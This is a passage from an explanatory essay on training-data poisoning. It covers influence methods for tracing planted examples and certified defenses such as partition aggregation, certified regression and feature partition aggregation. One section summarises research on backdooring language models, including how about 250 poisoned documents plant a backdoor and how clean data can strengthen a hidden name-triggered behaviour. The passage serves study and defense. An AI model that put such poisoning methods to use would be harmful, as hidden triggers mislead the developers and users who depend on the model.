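Running time is the other obstacle, as it is for TracIn. The largest model they tested was RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. Scoring the movie-review training data for one test input took 7.7 hours on a single older graphics processor, or about 2.5 hours per input when they processed five at once. At that rate, 100 inputs would take about ten days.

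They shortened this by making a rough first pass with very few checkpoints, then fully analyzing only the most suspicious inputs, perhaps a tenth of the total. This caused no meaningful loss of accuracy. The work can also be divided easily among many processors, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### Poisoned data in language models

Language models can help an attacker write poisoned text, as You, Hammoudeh and Lowd showed. They can also be poisoned themselves, and many are now far larger than RoBERTa-base. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. An attempt with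 100 failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

This fits FIT's assumption that a few planted examples have a strong effect, and 250 is well above the values of κ that Hammoudeh and Lowd used. But they never tested FIT at this scale, and it would take a lot of computation. Developers typically train a large language model on most of its data only once, so calculating a gradient for every document at even a single checkpoint would take roughly as much computation as the training itself. FIT would be more practical for fine-tuning, which uses much less data. In either case, it can find a backdoor only if at least one of the inputs being examined contains the trigger.

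Gradient methods also may not remain accurate in larger models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on data that included backdoor examples, then tried to find those examples. TracIn's AUPRC was between 0.05 and 0.07, and none of the six existing methods they compared, all based on parameter gradients, scored above about 0.11. GAS was not among the six, so the result doesn't show that it would fail too.

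Their own method scored about 1.0. Like GAS, it compares examples by cosine similarity, but it uses the model's internal representation of the text and the gradient of the loss with respect to that representation. A high score may partly reflect that the planted examples and the test input contain the same trigger. A shared trigger is good enough for finding planted data, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the behavior. *Delta-Influence* (2024) still uses influence functions, in a newer form, to trace abnormal predictions to poisoned examples.

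Another complication is that clean data can make poisoned data more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every prompt contained the name Michael, and no list contained any German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists from a copy without that instruction, for prompts with other names or none, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They suggest that the model learns from the contrast with the clean lists to connect German with the name rather than with the task.

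Someone who tested the 5,000 lists on their own would have judged them harmless. FIT avoids this mistake because it measures influence in a model trained on all the data together. But the clean lists also helped create the backdoor, and it is an open question whether GAS would rank the poisoned lists first.

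## Proving that a prediction cannot be changed

FIT searches for training examples with unusually strong influence, so it may miss an attack designed to look ordinary. Hammoudeh and Lowd's two certified defenses protect predictions without searching for planted data. They divide the data among many models and combine the models' predictions in a vote, so a limited attack can affect only a few votes.

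The approach comes from Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, who published *deep partition aggregation* in 2021. It splits the training examples among separate models, called submodels. The rule that assigns an example to a submodel depends on that example alone, so adding or deleting an example changes the training data of only one submodel. Suppose 61 of 101 spam filters trained this way classify a message as spam. An attacker who adds or deletes ten training emails can change at most ten votes, so spam still has a majority of at least 51 to 50.

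### Turning a number into a vote

Voting is harder to use when a model predicts a number, such as a house price, because the submodels rarely agree exactly. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) instead takes the median of the submodels' predictions and proves that it stays within a chosen limit.

Suppose five submodels predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and the claim is that their median stays at or below 6. Four submodels support the claim and three are enough, so it survives any one changed training example. At worst, the attacker turns the 2 into a huge number, and the median moves from 4 to 5. With two changes he could push it to 9. In general, the number of changes tolerated is

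*R* = (submodels at or below the limit) − (smallest majority).

The mean would not work here because an attacker who controls one prediction can move it by any amount. For a claim with two limits, such as that a predicted price is within 15% of the true price, they calculate *R* for each limit and take the smaller value.

Each prediction thus becomes a vote for or against "at most 6", and an existing certified classifier can then provide the guarantee. Any future voting-based classifier can be used the same way. To Hammoudeh and Lowd's knowledge, these were the first guarantees for individual regression predictions under poisoning that assumed nothing about the data distribution or the type of model.

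They built six methods on this reduction. The simplest use nearest neighbors as the voters. The predicted price of a house is the median price of the *k* most similar houses in the training data. A planted house can push one genuine house out of that group, so the same formula applies. If the group instead includes every house within a fixed distance, a planted house pushes nothing out and the guarantee roughly doubles. A prediction from neighbors priced at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 would then tolerate two insertions.

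The other four methods use submodels, which can be of any type as long as training is deterministic. In two of them, each block of data goes to several submodels, so there can be more submodels without any of them having less data. One changed example then affects several votes, and the defender has to find the smallest set of blocks an attacker could alter to affect enough submodels to change the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They used a standard optimization solver with a limit of 20 minutes per prediction. If the solver runs out of time, it can still return a valid but smaller guarantee.

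All of this assumes that a single changed example gives the attacker complete control of a submodel. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the *unit-cost assumption* and consider it too pessimistic. If each of the four supporting submodels in the example above needed two changes before its prediction exceeded 6, the attacker would need four changes to corrupt two submodels, so the median would tolerate three.

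To find out whether a submodel needs more than one change, they retrained it without each of its examples in turn, as in leave-one-out influence. If the prediction stays within the limit every time, no single deletion can push it past the limit. They could not do the same for insertions, because an attacker could insert any of an unlimited number of examples. The weighted methods therefore certify only against deletions. This still helps against planted data. If deleting any ten examples would leave the prediction within the limit, then ten planted examples cannot be the reason it is within the limit.

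The retraining is slow. For 51 submodels on one dataset of house prices, it increased training time on a single processor core from under two minutes to about seven hours.

### Which variant does best

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the methods on five regression datasets and measured *certified accuracy*, the share of test predictions that provably stay close to the true value under a given number of changes. "Close" meant within 15% for prices, 3°C for temperatures and three years for life expectancy. The table compares the unweighted overlapping ensemble, at the largest number of partitions they tried, with nearest neighbors. Both guarantees cover insertions and deletions.

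| Dataset | Single model, no guarantee | Smaller attack (changes) | Ensemble | Nearest neighbors | Larger attack (changes) | Ensemble | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames house prices | 90.4% | 20 | 56.4% | 51.2% | 80 | 0.6% | 40.1% |
| Austin house prices | 71.3% | 40 | 35.0% | 34.3% | 160 | 4.8% | 30.0% |
| Diamond prices | 73.6% | 150 | 56.3% | 14.8% | 600 | 0% | 9.6% |
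| Weather | 85.9% | 600 | 66.9% | 22.9% | 2,400 | 0% | 20.5% |
| Life expectancy | 92.7% | 30 | 49.0% | 28.5% | 120 | 0% | 8.5% |

Ensembles work better than nearest neighbors against small attacks but worse against large ones. The nearest-neighbor method is stable because it uses a very large neighborhood, about half of the training set. One planted house barely changes the median of half the houses in the data, but that median is also a crude estimate of any particular house's value.

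This weakness is clearest on a sixth dataset, which contains emails labeled as spam or legitimate. The nearest-neighbor method certified 58.3% of predictions against 180 changes, far more than any ensemble. But about 61% of the emails were legitimate, so a filter that let every email through would be right that often, whatever the attacker did.

The ensembles lose less accuracy when there is more training data to divide. Ames has about 2,600 training examples, so with 251 partitions each submodel learned from roughly ten houses. Certified accuracy against one change was 66.3%, compared with 90.4% accuracy for an ordinary model without a guarantee. With 25 partitions it was 86.8%, but the ensemble could not certify any predictions against 16 changes. The weather data had 308,000 examples, or about a hundred for each of 3,001 partitions, and certified accuracy against one change was 84.6%,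 only slightly below the ordinary model's accuracy.

Dropping the unit-cost assumption helped most on the larger datasets. The weighted overlapping ensemble certified 56.2% of predictions against 1,200 deletions from the weather data, while the unweighted one certified 25.8%.

### Splitting the features instead

Dividing up the examples doesn't help against an attacker who can alter a small part of every example. In a network of weather sensors, for instance, each sensor might supply one feature, or input value. An attacker who controls one sensor can then corrupt every training example and every new input. Defenses that measure an attack by the number of examples changed usually tolerate changes to less than 1% of them.

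Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, responded with *feature partition aggregation* (FPA), which gives every submodel all of the training examples but only some of the features. No two submodels share a feature, so a corrupted sensor can change only one vote. (An ℓ0 attack is one measured by how many features it alters, however much it alters them.)

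Suppose 25 submodels cast 16 votes for "rain", 7 for "dry" and 2 for "snow". Each corrupted feature can at worst move one vote from rain to dry, which narrows the gap by two. After four such moves rain still leads by 12 to 11, and a fifth would put dry ahead. Corrupting up to four features therefore cannot change the prediction. This limit is half the original gap of nine, rounded down.

A submodel uses the same features in training and on new inputs, so a corrupted feature affects only one vote and counts only once, whether it is corrupted in the training data, the new input or both. The same calculation therefore covers poisoning, evasion and backdoor attacks.

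The two votes for snow don't affect this count, but they can matter in a run-off, which Keivan Rezaei and colleagues had devised for deep partition aggregation. In the second round, each submodel votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scored higher. If both snow submodels scored rain above dry, rain wins this round by 18 to 7 and the prediction tolerates five corrupted features. The defender must also check that the attacker can't eliminate rain in the first round, but in this example that would take more changes.

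### Comparison with randomized ablation

The leading defense against this kind of attack was *randomized ablation*, which masks most of an input's features at random, classifies the result, and repeats this up to 100,000 times to find the most common label. Its guarantee holds only with high probability and covers only evasion attacks.

The table compares FPA with an improved version of randomized ablation on two image datasets, CIFAR10 (small color photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). It also compares them on the weather and Ames data, for which Hammoudeh and Lowd reused their regression method. A median guarantee of 13 pixels means that at least half of all test images were classified correctly and would still be classified correctly after any change to 13 pixels.

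| Dataset | Median guarantee, FPA | Median guarantee, ablation | Accuracy, FPA | Accuracy, ablation | FPA's speed advantage per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 13 pixels | 10 pixels | 62.4% | 64.7% | 743 times |
| MNIST | 12 pixels | 10 pixels | 87.2% | 93.1% | 235 times |
| Weather | 4 features | 1 feature | 76.1% | 75.2% | 3,134 times |
| Ames | 3 features | 1 feature | 65.5% | 67.2% | 1,082 times |

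Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the added protection against poisoning and backdoors as "essentially for free", which is fair as a comparison with randomized ablation. When they set FPA to match ablation's median guarantee, FPA was more accurate on all four datasets, with 75.0% on CIFAR10 and 96.1% on MNIST. With a simple vote instead of the run-off, however, FPA's median guarantee on MNIST was 9 pixels, below ablation's 10.

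On the weather and Ames data, FPA also had the advantage of using decision trees, which randomized ablation generally can't use. But when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted FPA to linear models, it still had better median guarantees and accuracy than randomized ablation.

How the features are divided among submodels matters a great deal for images. CIFAR10 images have 1,024 pixels, so with 115 submodels, each used about nine. Neighboring pixels carry similar information, and spacing each submodel's pixels evenly across the image raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over random division. For tabular data, random division did about as well as the alternatives.

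FPA took about ten times longer to train than randomized ablation on the image datasets, at the settings that gave the best median guarantees. On the tabular data, where it could use decision trees, it trained 18 to 60 times faster.

### What the guarantees leave out

FPA's guarantee is narrower than it can sound. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that on CIFAR10 it covers 41.0% of predictions against 1.25 million altered pixels, but those pixels must be at the same 25 positions in each of the 50,000 training images. An attacker who altered one pixel in each of a thousand images, at a different position in each, would make far fewer changes and still fall outside the guarantee.

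The main guarantee also assumes that the training labels are correct. Every submodel uses every label, so one false label could affect all the votes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the fraudster who marks his own messages as legitimate, although Hammoudeh and Lowd extend the theory to attackers who change labels. The regression defense covers false labels but not changes to the new input.

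The advice in Hammoudeh's dissertation to combine certified defenses with FIT seems sound. FIT can miss an attack that uses only a handful of planted examples, but a certificate is most likely to hold against an attack that small. A larger attack may exceed the certificate but gives FIT more planted examples to find. The dissertation includes no experiment combining the two, so the benefit is still a conjecture.

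In the dissertation's last chapter, Hammoudeh writes that certified methods won't be practical until they sacrifice much less accuracy, though he considers it unrealistic to expect no loss at all. He also asks whether effective defenses against combined training and test attacks exist for other kinds of change, such as small alterations to every pixel. The one earlier defense he knew of that covered both training and test attacks gave only minimal guarantees.

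Hammoudeh gives "honest poison" as an example of harmful data that no attacker planted. Code-writing models, for instance, learn from the buggy or insecure code that people post in public repositories. He also thinks regulators are unlikely to keep letting developers put performance ahead of everything else.

### Certified defenses since then

To address the loss of accuracy, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces the unit-cost assumption, as Hammoudeh and Lowd had urged. Its method, EnsembleCert, uses knowledge of how each submodel responds to false labels to give much tighter guarantees for the whole ensemble. With robust submodels, a few partitions gave stronger guarantees than a very large number. EnsembleCert improves on retraining without each example, but it covers only attacks on labels, and its exact version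 needs very wide neural networks.

The same experiments suggest that splitting a model into an ensemble can hide robustness that it already had. Hammoudeh and Lowd had themselves found, for example, that dividing a nearest-neighbor model into many smaller ones roughly halves its expected guarantee, because the attacker needs to corrupt only half of the submodels and can ignore the rest of the data.

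*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses a single model instead of a vote. It follows the model through training and calculates limits on what a permitted attack could do to it. For regression, this gives an upper limit on the average error over a test set, whereas Hammoudeh and Lowd certify each prediction separately. In one comparison on MNIST, deep partition aggregation needed 3,000 submodels, though it also covered a wider range of attacks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the method and suggests combining it with voting.

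Exact answers are hard to compute. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that finding the smallest number of false labels that would change a prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so they calculate upper and lower bounds instead. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for exact results because the approximations in earlier work can fail to certify safe predictions.

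*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) is the closest response to Hammoudeh's question about combined attacks. Rose and Oprea set separate limits on how many training examples an attacker may alter, how much their features and labels may change, and how much the test input may change. Their method trains models on random samples of the data with noise added, then averages the predictions. If the noise makes the clean and altered data hard enough to tell apart, the attack can't shift the average enough to change the final prediction. The framework covers many kinds of change that FPA does not, including small alterations to every pixel, but it doesn't cover attacks that add or delete examples.

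Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) report better guarantees against evasion attacks than earlier methods, including FPA, on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. Their paper, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, replaces the ensemble with a single classifier, Box-NN, which represents each class by a set of boxes. Each box allows a range of values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, so changing one pixel changes the distance by at most one. Box-NN's guarantees don't cover poisoned training data, so it does not replace FPA against an attacker who controls a sensor during both training and testing.

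*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends Levine and Feizi's version of voting beyond images and tables to networks of linked items, where the examples aren't independent. The method remains valid as long as the rule that assigns an item to a partition doesn't depend on other items that an attacker could change.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends it to models that write text, treating the choice of each token as a vote among all possible tokens. It also certifies groups of predictions together. Suppose an attacker can corrupt only one submodel, but would need to corrupt a different one to change each of two correct predictions. Neither prediction can be certified on its own, but certifying them together shows that at least one must stay correct, because the attacker can't corrupt both submodels.
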